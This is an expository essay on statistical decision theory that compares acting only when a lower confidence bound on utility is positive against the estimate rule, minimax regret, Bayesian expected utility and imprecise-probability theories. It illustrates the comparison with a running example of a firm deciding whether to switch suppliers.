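# Should an agent act only when a lower confidence bound on the action's utility is positive?

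## What is the rule, and what does its confidence level promise?

Statistical decision theory is the study of how to choose when the evidence about the consequences is limited and noisy. In one of its simplest problems, an agent (a person, an organisation or a piece of software) must either take some action or leave things as they are. A hospital can adopt a new drug or keep the standard one, and a program that buys a firm's supplies can switch to a new supplier or stay with the present one. The agent estimates, with some error, how much better the action would be. It can act whenever the estimate is positive, or it can be more careful and act only when a lower confidence bound on the benefit is positive. This bound is a deliberately low figure computed from the same data.

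The careful policy is common in practice, usually under another name. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, describes the convention in medicine, where researchers treat the existing treatment as the status quo and recommend the new one only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that it is no better. The US Food and Drug Administration follows the same pattern when it approves drugs. The policy is newer in software, where *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) develops lower confidence bounds for AI agents that must judge whether a change to themselves is an improvement.

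### The default, the estimate and the bound

The default is what happens if the agent does not act, and its utility is zero by convention. The utility of an action is its value, after accounting for the resources it uses, minus the value of the default, so utility is positive when acting is better than not acting. The agent never observes the true average utility, θ. It has an estimate y, measured from data, and a standard error s, which is the typical size of the sampling error in y.

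Suppose an ordering agent has placed some trial orders with a new supplier. It estimates that switching would save 2.0 dollars per order after switching costs, with a standard error of 1.5 dollars. The default is to stay with the current supplier.

A lower confidence bound is a number computed from data that lies at or below θ in at least a stated share of repeated samples. The error level α is the largest permitted probability that the bound lies above θ, so a 95% bound has α = 0.05. If the error in y follows the normal (bell-shaped) curve and the agent knows s, the bound is

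L = y − z·s,

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α: 1.645 for a 95% bound and 1.282 for a 90% bound. The formula works because L lies above θ only when y overshoots θ by more than z standard errors, and a normal error does that with probability α whatever θ happens to be.

The lower-bound rule is to act only if L exceeds a cut-off, which is zero unless stated otherwise. For the supplier, the 95% bound is 2.0 − 1.645 × 1.5 = −0.47, so the agent does not switch. With the same data but a higher tolerance for error, the 90% bound is 2.0 − 1.282 × 1.5 = +0.08, so the agent switches.

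The statistician Jerzy Neyman set out the theory behind such bounds in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937). A short part of the paper covers what he called one-sided estimation, for problems in which only one limit matters. In one of his examples, a grower wants to know the smallest gain in yield that a new variety of cereal is likely to give over the established standard. That is a lower bound on the utility of an action relative to a default.

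Neyman also required that a good lower bound fall far below the true value as rarely as possible. This requirement is needed because an agent can produce a valid bound while ignoring its data. Suppose it reports plus infinity with probability 5% and minus infinity otherwise. Its bound lies below θ 95% of the time, as a 95% bound should, but the agent acts on a random 5% of all proposals. Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, point to a trivial confidence set of this kind. Neyman's requirement, which they state under its modern name, excludes it. A bound is "uniformly most accurate" if no other valid bound is less likely to fall short of θ by any given amount. In the normal case with a known standard error, y − z·s has that property.

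### The same rule as a one-sided test

A one-sided test rejects the hypothesis "θ is zero or less" if the estimate y divided by its standard error s exceeds z. This condition is equivalent to y − z·s > 0, so the test rejects exactly when the lower bound is positive, and an agent that acts on rejection is following the lower-bound rule. Andrews and Chen make this point with a job training programme that a government may extend to a whole population or not at all.

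In the supplier example, the ratio is 2.0/1.5 = 1.33, which is between 1.282 and 1.645. The p-value is 0.09, meaning that if θ were zero, an estimate of 2.0 or more would occur about 9% of the time. The agent therefore switches at any error level above 0.09 but not below it.

The equivalence holds between a bound and its own matching test. A different valid test can reject while a given bound is still negative, and *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* gives an example for pass/fail data. Each comparison between an old and a new version ends in a gain, a loss or no change. The average gain is (2q − 1)d, where d is the share of comparisons that end in a change and q is the share of those changes that are gains. Showing that q exceeds one half is enough to show that the average gain is positive. A numerical lower bound on the average gain must also allow for error in d, so it can be at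 or below zero even when a test has shown that q exceeds one half.

### What the error level limits

Suppose the action is not beneficial, so θ is zero or negative. The agent acts only if L is above zero, which also puts L above θ. The bound has then failed, and a valid bound fails with probability at most α. So the agent carries out any given non-beneficial action with probability at most α, regardless of how many proposals are good or how good they are.

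The probability of wrongly passing a supplier reaches its limit when θ is zero. With a standard error of 1.5 and a 95% bound, a supplier who saves nothing passes 5% of the time, and one who costs the firm 1.5 per order passes 0.4% of the time. The confidence level does not limit the probability of the opposite mistake, rejecting a supplier who would save the firm money. A supplier who truly saves 2.0 per order passes in only 38% of repeated trials, and the agent forgoes the saving in the other 62%.

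Neyman justified a confidence level by its long-run frequency. A statistician who always follows the procedure at the 99% level will make correct statements in about 99% of cases, even if the cases are unlike each other. Neyman imagined a thousand estimation problems, each with its own unknown quantity and its own kind of data. The same holds for an agent that decides about suppliers one day and delivery routes the next. But Neyman denied that the level gives the probability that a particular interval, once computed, contains the true value, because by then the value is either inside the interval or outside it.

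α is not the probability that an executed action is a bad one. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list the belief that it is among 25 common misreadings. They point out that if the hypothesis of no benefit is true and the agent rejects it, the chance of error is 100%, not 5%. Across many decisions, the share of executed actions that are mistakes depends on how many of the proposed actions were bad, which α does not measure.

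To give a probability for this particular case, the agent needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different values of θ were before the data came in. Suppose the ordering agent's experience with suppliers amounts to a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1.0. Combined with the estimate of 2.0, this prior gives a probability of about 77% that switching is worthwhile. A very wide, nearly flat prior gives about 91%. The 95% lower bound is −0.47 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the prior.

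Trained people confuse these quantities very often. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statistics teachers. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers read about a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 and judged six statements about it, all of them false. One statement was that the true mean exceeds zero with a probability of at least 95%. A user of the lower-bound rule might misread a positive bound in the same way. About 2% of the participants rejected all six statements, and experience made practically no difference. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire's methodology, so the exact percentage should be treated with some caution. Studies with different instruments also found high error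 rates, though these varied considerably.

The error rate α also does not measure how bad a mistake would be. Suppose one harmful proposal loses 0.15 per order and is measured with a standard error of 1.5, while another loses 15 and has a standard error of 150. Each lies a tenth of a standard error below zero, so each passes the 95% rule with the same probability, about 4%, although the second loss is a hundred times as large. Manski objects to hypothesis tests in medicine for this reason. He argues that a given error probability should be less acceptable when the difference in patient welfare is larger, and the tests do not account for that difference. The same holds for gains. Greenland and colleagues stress that a significant result need not be an important one. An estimated saving of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05 has a 95% lower bound of about +0.02 and passes, while the supplier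 with an estimated saving of 2.0 does not.

### Conditions for a valid bound

All of this assumes that the bound fails no more often than α, which correct arithmetic alone cannot ensure. The data must also represent the situation in which the agent will act. Neyman warned that conclusions from a systematically selected sample are, as a rule, false. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) states the corresponding assumption for policy choice, that the sample comes from the population to which the policy will apply. If the new supplier gave unusually good prices on the trial orders to win the contract, y estimates the average for those orders, not for future ones. The standard error doesn't reflect this difference, because it measures only the scatter within the sample.

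The error model has to be right too. The formula y − z·s assumes that s is known, but an agent normally estimates s from the same few observations. For normal data, Neyman gave the bound as the sample mean minus t·s, where t comes from Student's distribution and is larger than z in small samples. If the ordering agent's figures come from ten trial orders, t at the 90% level is 1.383 and the bound is 2.0 − 1.383 × 1.5 = −0.07, so the agent stays, whereas using z it would have switched.

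Pass/fail data need a different method. Suppose the new supplier delivered on time in ten out of ten trials. The usual standard error for a proportion is zero, so the normal formula gives a lower bound of 100% on the on-time rate, which is absurd after ten trials. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* uses the exact bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For k successes in m trials, this bound is the success rate at which k or more successes would occur with probability α (equivalently, the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and m − k + 1). For ten out of ten at the 95% level, the bound is the tenth root of 0.05, or about 74%.

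Finally, the agent must fix the analysis before it sees the results. Greenland and colleagues say that every statistical method makes assumptions about how the analysis is conducted, and they insist that α is part of a study's design. In the supplier example, an agent that computes the 95% bound, dislikes the refusal and turns to the 90% bound is in effect working at α = 0.10, whatever it reports. Testing several outcomes and reporting the most favourable, or collecting data until an ordinary bound turns positive, also breaks the guarantee.

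### The estimate rule and regret

The natural alternative is the estimate rule, under which the agent acts whenever its estimate is positive. Economists call this the empirical success rule, a name that dates from a 2004 article by Manski. *Starting Small* (2024) states the rule for an estimated average effect, with a coin toss if the estimate is zero. With normal errors, the estimate rule is the lower-bound rule at α = 0.5, since z is then zero, and a worthless action passes half the time. The ordering agent switches under this rule because its estimate, 2.0, is positive.

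Comparing the two rules requires a measure that counts both kinds of mistake and weighs each by its size. Regret, the average utility lost by using a rule instead of making the best choice given the true θ, does this. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) contains the simplest version: acting when θ is negative loses the size of θ, not acting when θ is positive loses θ, and a correct choice loses nothing. The regret is the loss from a mistake times its probability. If the supplier truly saves 2.0 per order, an agent using the 95% rule refuses it 62% of the time, so the regret is 0.62 × 2.0, or about 1.2 per order.

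Opocher describes the ideal chooser in this definition as an oracle that knows the true value of every policy. To interpret regret, he imagines a policymaker who must compensate people for every wrong decision. The largest regret across all states of the world is then the most compensation the policymaker should expect to pay. He also notes that regret is an average over the samples the agent might have drawn. Like α, it is a measure of a procedure before the sample is drawn, not of the recommendation that one sample has produced.

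An agent that uses a confidence interval to compare worst-case regrets can still end up with the estimate rule. For the supplier, the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors gives an interval from −0.47 to 4.47. The worst regret within that interval is 0.47 if the agent switches and 4.47 if it stays, so the agent switches. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* proves that this comparison favours acting whenever the estimate is positive, however wide the interval, and Andrews and Chen obtain the same result. The confidence level affects the lower-bound rule because that rule depends only on whether the bottom of the interval is above zero.

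## What does the rule lose and gain against acting on expected utility?

An agent that maximises expected utility acts whenever the average utility of acting, over everything it considers possible, is positive, so it needs a prior over θ. Without a prior, it can still calculate a rule's regret at each value of θ and look at the worst case. Both approaches lead to similar conclusions about the lower-bound rule, at least for a single decision on fixed data with normal errors and a known standard error.

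### Regret at each value of θ

The estimate y has mean θ and standard deviation s. It therefore falls below z·s with probability Φ(z − θ/s), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. If θ is positive, an agent that refuses forgoes θ, so the regret of the rule "act if y exceeds z·s" is

θ·Φ(z − θ/s).

If θ is negative, the agent loses |θ| by acting, which happens with probability Φ(θ/s − z). The regret is then

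|θ|·Φ(θ/s − z).

When z = 0, these become the regret of the estimate rule, which is |θ|·Φ(−|θ|/s) whether θ is positive or negative. *How Much to Experiment?* (Kawato and Sakaguchi, 2026) uses the same expression for the loss to people who receive the worse of two treatments after a trial.

The estimate rule has a regret of 0.18 whether the supplier truly saves or costs 2.0 per order. The 95% rule has a regret of about 1.2 in the first case and 0.003 in the second.

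Regret is small when θ is near zero, because a wrong choice loses little, and when θ is far from zero, because the data nearly always lead the agent to the right choice. It is largest in between. The estimate rule's largest regret is 0.17s, at θ = ±0.75s, where the agent chooses wrongly 23% of the time. The 95% rule's largest regret is 0.84s, at θ = 1.46s, where the agent refuses a beneficial action 57% of the time. The table gives the largest regret on each side of zero for several confidence levels.

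| Rule | z | Largest regret, beneficial actions | Largest regret, harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate rule | 0 | 0.17s, at θ = 0.75s | 0.17s, at θ = −0.75s |
| 90% bound | 1.282 | 0.64s, at θ = 1.27s | 0.019s, at θ = −0.46s |
| 95% bound | 1.645 | 0.84s, at θ = 1.46s | 0.008s, at θ = −0.41s |
| 99% bound | 2.326 | 1.26s, at θ = 1.87s | 0.001s, at θ = −0.34s |

Whatever the new supplier is like, an agent using the 95% rule has an expected loss of at most about 1 cent per order relative to keeping the current supplier, compared with 26 cents under the estimate rule (right-hand column). But the worst expected loss from refusing a good supplier rises from 26 cents to about 1.26 dollars per order (the column next to it).

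More data reduce both figures, since everything in the table is proportional to s, but the 95% rule needs far more data to reach the same worst case. *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules* (Manski and Tetenov, 2015) proposes making a trial large enough to keep the maximum regret within a tolerable amount ε, and suggests setting ε to the smallest difference between treatments that matters clinically. Suppose the firm will tolerate a maximum regret of 10 cents per order, and that ten trial orders gave the standard error of 1.5. The agent then needs about 65 trial orders under the estimate rule and nearly 1,600 under the 95% rule. The ratio is about 24 for any tolerance, because it is the square of 0.84/0.17.

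Neither rule is better at every θ, so using a 95% bound isn't an outright blunder. A rule is inadmissible if some other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. In *The Quantile Performance of Statistical Treatment Rules Using Hypothesis Tests*, Manski and Tetenov (2014) recall Karlin and Rubin's 1956 theorem, which covers trials with success-or-failure outcomes and a known success rate for the existing treatment. If welfare is proportional to the success rate, the admissible rules are exactly those that adopt the innovation when its observed success rate passes some threshold. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one threshold over another. To choose one, the agent has to weigh regret at some values of θ against regret at others, either by considering the worst case or by using a prior.

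### Why the estimate rule has the smallest worst case

In a 2004 article on the empirical success rule, Manski applied the minimax-regret criterion to treatment choice, which means choosing the rule with the smallest maximum regret. In the symmetric normal problem, this is the estimate rule, and no other rule based on the data, even a randomised one, has a maximum regret below 0.17s.

*Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov, 2023) describes the usual method of proof as a fictitious game. The agent picks a rule, and an opponent, "nature", picks the state of the world to make regret large. Nature has to compromise on the size of the effect, because a larger effect makes mistakes more harmful but also easier to avoid.

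Kawato and Sakaguchi's proof follows this pattern. Suppose that a fair coin toss sets θ to +t or −t. An agent that knows this should act when the data are more probable under +t than under −t. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 2ty/s², which is positive exactly when y is. The estimate rule therefore minimizes the agent's average regret, and its regret is t·Φ(−t/s) at both values of θ. Any other rule has at least that much regret on average over the two values, so it has at least that much at one of them. Taking t = 0.75s shows that every rule has a worst-case regret of at least 0.17s, and the estimate rule's regret never exceeds that amount.

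Kawato and Sakaguchi prove the result for a trial with half the subjects on each treatment, a normally distributed difference in means, and known upper limits on the size of the effect and on the variance, though the agent need not know the variance itself. The proof requires a limit on the effect because their measure of regret also includes the loss during the trial, when half the subjects receive the worse treatment. Once the data are collected, that loss is the same for every rule, and the remaining regret has a maximum of 0.17s however large θ is.

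The estimate rule is minimax mainly because of a symmetry assumption. For every possible gain, a loss of the same size must also be possible, and the agent must weigh them equally. Tetenov's *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* drops the equal weights. The range of possible effects can also be lopsided. Suppose the firm knows that no supplier can save it more than $0.50 per order, although a bad one could cost it several dollars. The worst case can then no longer be an even chance of +1.1 or −1.1, and the estimate rule is no longer minimax. The threshold that makes the two worst cases equal is z = 0.14, which corresponds to a lower bound at about the 56% level. This knowledge justifies some caution, but much less than a 95% bound involves.

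Stoye's *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (2009) calculates exact regret instead of relying on large-sample approximations. It finds that empirical success rules often approximate the minimax-regret rules well, but differ from them significantly in small samples and under certain sample designs. Guggenberger and colleagues study a decision maker who cares about a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, instead of the average. With that goal, every rule has the same maximum regret when the sample has fixed numbers of treated and untreated subjects, so minimax regret can't be used to choose between them. The case for the estimate rule therefore applies to agents that care about average utility.

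Sometimes even unlimited data would not determine θ. For example, more trial orders at special prices would not reveal the new supplier's ordinary prices. Economists call this partial identification. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) show in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that when it is severe enough, there are infinitely many minimax-regret rules, all of which sometimes randomise. The plain estimate rule never randomises, so it is not a minimax-regret rule in these cases.

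*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) argues against judging rules by their average regret over samples. Two rules can have the same average regret even though one occasionally does very badly, and the paper argues that the usual criterion leads to choices that are too sensitive to sampling noise. It proposes averaging the square of regret instead. The best rules then treat only a fraction of the population, and the fraction grows as the evidence gets stronger. An ordering agent with this aim would split its orders between the two suppliers. This is more cautious than the estimate rule, but in a different way from refusing every supplier whose lower bound is negative.

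### Averaging over a prior

Now suppose that the agent does have a prior for θ, normal with mean m and standard deviation τ. The mean m is the average utility of proposals of this kind before any data come in, and τ is their spread. After observing y, the agent's expected utility from acting is the average of m and y weighted by their precisions:

(m/τ² + y/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²).

This is positive exactly when

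y > −m·s²/τ².

The Bayesian agent acts on that condition and the lower-bound rule on y > z·s, so the two coincide when

z = −m·s/τ².

If m is zero, then z is zero, because a prior centred on zero shrinks the estimate towards zero without changing its sign. With the prior used earlier for the supplier, which has mean zero and standard deviation 1.0, the estimate of 2.0 shrinks to 0.62, and the agent still switches. So believing that most effects are small, and that an estimate this large is probably exaggerated, gives the agent no reason to require a positive lower bound. Neither does having a very wide prior. The agent has a reason only if its prior has a negative mean, which means it expects proposals of this kind to make things worse on average.

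Suppose the agent is moderately sceptical, with m = −1 and τ = 2, so it expects about 31% of suppliers to be an improvement. The expected saving from switching is (−1 × 2.25 + 2 × 4)/6.25 = 0.92 per order, so the agent switches. It would switch for any estimate above 0.56, which is equivalent to requiring a positive lower bound at about the 65% level (z = 0.375).

When τ = 2, the Bayesian rule matches the 95% rule only if the prior mean is about −4.4, which implies that only 1.4% of proposals are beneficial. To match the 90% rule, whose bound the supplier just passes, the prior mean must be about −3.4, which implies that 4.4% are beneficial.

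These shares depend on how noisy the data are. By the formula above, a prior that justifies the threshold z makes a share Φ(−z·τ/s) of proposals beneficial. This share is tiny when τ is large compared with s, and grows as τ shrinks. For example, with m = −1 and τ = 0.95, the 95% rule is again the Bayesian one, although about 15% of proposals are beneficial. The agent then expects nearly all suppliers to lie within a couple of dollars of −1, and an estimate with a standard error of 1.5 is weak evidence against that expectation. The 95% rule therefore fits proposals that are either overwhelmingly bad, or slightly bad on average with little variation compared with the noise.

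An agent can also compare the rules by what they earn on average over the prior. Let w be the square root of s² + τ², and let φ be the density of the standard normal distribution. An agent that acts whenever y exceeds c earns, per proposal,

m·Φ((m − c)/w) + (τ²/w)·φ((c − m)/w).

The table applies this formula to suppliers with τ = 2 and s = 1.5, in dollars per order. It counts every proposal, including those the agent refuses.

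| Prior mean | Share beneficial | Estimate rule | 95% rule | Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| −1 | 31% | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| −4.4 | 1.4% | −0.04 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With a prior mean of zero, the 95% rule gives up nearly 40% of the available gain. With the very pessimistic prior, the estimate rule loses money because so many of the positive estimates come from bad suppliers. The 95% rule is the best possible with that prior, though it earns barely more than never switching.

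The 95% rule starts to earn more than the estimate rule at a prior mean of about −1.8, where 19% of suppliers are beneficial. This is well short of the extreme prior that would make the 95% rule optimal. An agent that knew its prior was in this range would do better than both rules by using the intermediate threshold that the prior implies.

### Why one confidence level cannot fit every decision

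The Bayesian condition requires the estimate to exceed a multiple of s², while the lower-bound rule requires it to exceed a multiple of s, so a fixed confidence level can match a given prior at only one value of s. For example, a prior with m = −4.4 and τ = 2 matches the 95% rule's threshold of z = 1.65 when s = 1.5. If more trial orders reduce s to 0.5, the Bayesian threshold falls to z = 0.55, and if s is 3, it rises to z = 3.3. For this prior, the 95% rule is therefore too strict about precise estimates and too lenient about noisy ones.

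The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) makes the same point in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing* with the example of a company that can adopt an innovation for $10,000. The company's prior for the benefit has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $100,000, so before any experiment it expects adoption to lose $10,000. If an experiment measures the benefit with a standard error of $100,000, a Bayesian company should adopt when the estimated benefit exceeds $20,000, which is an estimated net gain of $10,000. That net gain is 0.1 standard errors above zero, so the Bayesian threshold is equivalent to requiring a positive 54% lower bound. Requiring a positive 95% lower bound would raise the threshold for the estimated net gain to about $164,500.

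Gelman was replying to the psychologist Daniël Lakens, who had suggested that any yes-or-no decision of this sort depends on a critical value, which one can convert into a p-value. Gelman accepts that the conversion is possible for a given set of data. But the resulting p-value changes with the cost, the prior and the standard error, so no one could fix it beforehand as a threshold.

Gelman also looks for preferences that would make a fixed threshold right. It would be right if the agent cared only about whether its decision was correct, not how much it gained or lost. With a flat prior, such an agent should use a 95% bound if it considers any false execution 19 times as bad as any missed opportunity. He finds these preferences strange because the agent would value a gain of a billion dollars no more than a gain of 50 cents.

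### Claxton's argument and the reply about priors

The best-known case against significance thresholds in decisions comes from health economics. *The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) considers an authority that must decide, on uncertain evidence, whether to pay for a new treatment. The treatment's incremental net benefit is the value of the extra health it produces compared with the alternative, minus its extra cost. As *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020) presents the reasoning, the authority should adopt the treatment if the mean incremental net benefit is positive, whether or not it differs significantly from zero.

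The argument has three premises. First, the authority must choose one of the two treatments and cannot postpone the decision, because patients need treatment in the meantime and declining the new treatment means giving them the old one. Second, missing a benefit is as bad for a patient as suffering a loss of the same size. Third, it doesn't matter which treatment is current practice.

The supplier example shows why the last premise matters. The 95% rule keeps the firm with its present supplier. If the firm had started with the other supplier and had the same price data, the rule would keep it there too. Assuming negligible switching costs, the proposed change would have an estimated utility of −2.0 and a lower bound of about −4.5. Two firms with the same evidence and interests would therefore buy from different suppliers indefinitely because of where they started. Under the estimate rule,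 both would choose the supplier that looks cheaper. Manski and Tetenov, in their 2014 paper, object to the same asymmetry in drug and device trials, where convention allows a 5% chance of wrongly approving an innovation but a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly rejecting one. They call this unequal treatment of the two hypotheses illogical under statistical decision theory.

Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, reach Claxton's conclusion for a different problem, the choice between statistical models that guide medical decisions. They write that when a decision is unavoidable, one should take the option with the highest expected utility whatever the p-value. If the agent can wait and collect more data, waiting is a third option, and its expected utility depends on the standard error. Claxton also assumes that the default is neither safer nor easier to return to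 than the new action. Where one of these assumptions is false, the argument needs adjusting, but a 95% bound is not necessarily the right adjustment.

A more general reply is that expected utility requires a prior, and the agent may have none that it or anyone else believes. In their work on clinical trials, Manski and Tetenov find the Bayesian approach compelling for a decision maker with a credible prior, but they observe that Bayesian statisticians have long struggled to say how to specify one and that experts still disagree about it. They conclude that decision makers probably often lack a credible prior. Gelman, who favours the Bayesian approach, concedes that a Bayesian decision analysis has "lots of knobs you can turn", so a researcher has many ways to make a mistake or to cheat. In the supplier example, moving the prior mean from −1 to −4.4 changes the decision, and a firm with little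 experience of new suppliers might have trouble saying which is nearer the truth.

The reply is good against anyone who claims to know the right prior. But it doesn't support a 95% bound, because the standard criteria for choosing without a prior yield other rules. Minimax regret, the criterion that Manski and Tetenov mainly use, yields the estimate rule in the symmetric problem. The older maximin criterion selects the rule whose lowest expected utility is highest. Any rule that sometimes acts has a negative expected utility at some negative θ, whereas never acting guarantees zero, so under maximin the agent should ignore its data and never act. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that ignoring all data is maximin-optimal in a much wider class of problems. The 95% rule is more cautious than the estimate rule but less cautious than never acting. An agent without a prior needs some further reason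 to choose it, such as an aversion to ambiguity or a judgement that losses from acting are worse than equal losses from refusing.

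## What reasons are there for deciding by the lower bound?

An agent that can't settle on one prior may still be able to rule many out. The firm in the supplier example might not know whether new suppliers are, on average, slightly worse or much worse than its present one, but it can be sure that most of them won't save it ten dollars per order. Several theories of choice represent such an agent's beliefs as a set of probability distributions. In three of them, an agent with a safe default acts only if the action has positive expected utility under every distribution in the set. To get the lower-bound rule from these theories, the agent has to use a confidence set as its set of distributions.

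### Choosing by the least favourable belief

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg proposed a thought experiment with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. A person wins $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn at random. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the known urn. No single probability fits these preferences. Preferring to bet on red in the known urn implies that red has less than an even chance in the unknown one. Black would then have more than an even chance there, so a bet on black in the unknown urn would be better than either bet on the known urn.

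Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, adopt the explanation that the person has too little information to form a prior, so they consider a set of priors and value each bet at its lowest expected utility over the set. Someone who thinks that the unknown urn has between 40 and 60 red balls values a bet on either colour there at $40 (counting utility in dollars) and a bet on either colour in the known urn at $50.

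Their 1989 theorem identifies the preferences that fit this description. Expected-utility theory requires that a person who prefers one option to another still prefer it when both are mixed, by the same lottery, with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only if the third option has the same outcome in every state of the world, because an uncertain one might offset the uncertainty in one of the original options but not the other. They also assume uncertainty aversion: if a person is indifferent between two options, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. In the unknown urn, tossing a coin to choose the colour gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth $50 and each colour alone $40. Together with standard conditions such as transitivity, these assumptions hold exactly when a person ranks options by their lowest expected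 utility over some set of priors.

If the default is certain to have zero utility, such an agent acts only if the lowest expected utility of acting is positive. If the set included every possible θ, the agent would never act, as under the maximin criterion. Data can change its decision only by making the set smaller.

### Leaving the default only for something better

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they aren't. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986) turns this distinction into a theory in which some options are not comparable. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability distribution in a set. If the first option has the higher expected utility under some of the distributions and the second under others, the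 agent has no preference between them. Bewley also assumes inertia, which means that the agent leaves the status quo only for an option that is better in this sense.

If the firm's set of beliefs allows average savings from −0.47 to 4.47 per order, switching and staying are not comparable, and the firm stays. A firm that started with the other supplier would stay there too. Bewley sees this dependence on the starting point as realistic, though it counted earlier as an objection to the 95% rule. Two Bayesians who have the same aims and information but choose differently must have different probabilities, so they should be willing to bet against each other. People often disagree about decisions but rarely bet on the outcome. In Bewley's theory, both firms can be reasonable without wanting to bet.

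Bewley writes that inertia is an extra assumption, consistent with rationality but not implied by it, and that choosing an option that is not comparable with the status quo would be equally rational. By this standard, a firm that switched because its estimate was 2.0 would also have acted rationally. His theory therefore permits the lower-bound rule without requiring it. Inertia does give the firm some protection and some simplicity. Without it, an agent choosing haphazardly among incomparable options could end up back where it began, having paid a little at each step. An agent that moves only to something better never returns to its starting point, and it also changes its plans less often.

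The two theories disagree when the default's outcome is also uncertain. Suppose the present supplier charges the market price, which may rise by 4 dollars per order, and a new supplier offers a fixed price 2 dollars above today's. The probability of a rise is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Staying has an expected extra cost of up to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 dollars and switching a certain extra cost of 2 dollars, so the maxmin agent switches. Bewley's agent considers how much switching saves compared with staying, which is +2 if the price rises and −2 if it doesn't. The lowest expected saving is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.8, so this agent stays. Bewley points out that people with maxmin preferences would be keen to buy insurance and that those with Bewley preferences might not be. The lower-bound rule also applies to the difference between the action and the default, so in such cases it agrees with Bewley's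 theory and not with maxmin.

### Buying prices and selling prices

The statistician Peter Walley arrived at a similar rule by thinking about prices. The Bayesian statistician Bruno de Finetti had assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price would be willing to sell it at that price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Walley built a full theory on the criticism in 1991. In that theory each gamble has a lower prevision, which De Cooman, in *Imprecise probabilities*, defines as the highest price a person will pay for it (strictly, the least upper bound of such prices). Someone who would pay for a gamble would also take it for free, so an agent accepts a gamble if its lower prevision is positive.

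*Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) also describes the lower prevision as the lowest expectation of the gamble over a set of probability distributions. The matching upper prevision is the highest expectation, and it serves as a selling price. The person neither buys nor sells at prices between the two. With savings between −0.47 and 4.47, the firm would switch if the new supplier added a discount of more than 0.47 per order. Refusing to switch without the discount doesn't commit the firm to thinking that switching is a bad idea.

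A lower bound can be too low if it is computed from separate ranges, as one of Walley's examples shows. A person judges that the home team in a football match is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. A gamble pays 1 for a win, −1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Its lowest expectation under these judgements is zero, because a win is never less probable than a draw. But the person might record only the separate ranges that the judgements imply, from 1/3 to 1/2 for a win and from 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw. A win could then have probability 1/3 while a draw has probability 1/2, and the lowest expectation falls to −1/6. An ordering agent makes the same mistake if it subtracts the new supplier's highest plausible price from the present supplier's lowest. A bound computed directly on the difference will usually be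 higher if the two prices are linked.

### From a confidence set to a set of beliefs

None of these theories determines where the set of probabilities comes from. The simplest way to obtain the lower-bound rule is to admit every distribution that gives probability 1 to θ being at or above the lower bound L, and no others. The least favourable of these puts all its probability on L, so the lowest expected utility is L. This choice of set commits the agent to two things that the data don't require. The agent gives no weight to values below L, although L exceeds θ in up to a share α of samples. It also takes the belief that θ is exactly L as seriously as any other in the set.

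Correct coverage alone doesn't make either commitment sensible. An example in *Credibility of Confidence Sets* has a parameter with two possible values and an observation with three. The first observation has probability 0.95 under one value, the second has probability 0.95 under the other, and the third has probability 0.025 under both. A set that includes each value only after the observation most likely under it has 95% coverage. After the third observation the set is empty, even though that observation is no evidence for one value over the other. If the agent treated this set as its beliefs, it would have no beliefs left, and every action would pass a worst-case test.

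Another example there, from the statistician David Cox, involves a measurement whose standard error is 1 or 5 with equal probability, and the agent knows which one applied. A lower bound that subtracts 6.4 from the measurement in both cases is valid at the 95% level overall. But it fails 10% of the time when the measurement is noisy and practically never when it is precise, so for an agent that knows its measurement was noisy, it is a 90% bound. The formula y − z·s avoids this problem because it uses the standard error that actually applied.

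A more ambitious approach starts from a set of priors and updates each one. Bewley claims in *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference* that some standard uses of classical statistics are Knightian in spirit, even though their formal justification rests on long-run frequencies. Bewley (2011), in *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, makes this claim precise for linear regression with normal errors. Each degree of uncertainty aversion, on a standardised scale, corresponds to a set of priors centred on a uniform one, and the resulting posterior means form a set with the properties of an ordinary confidence region.

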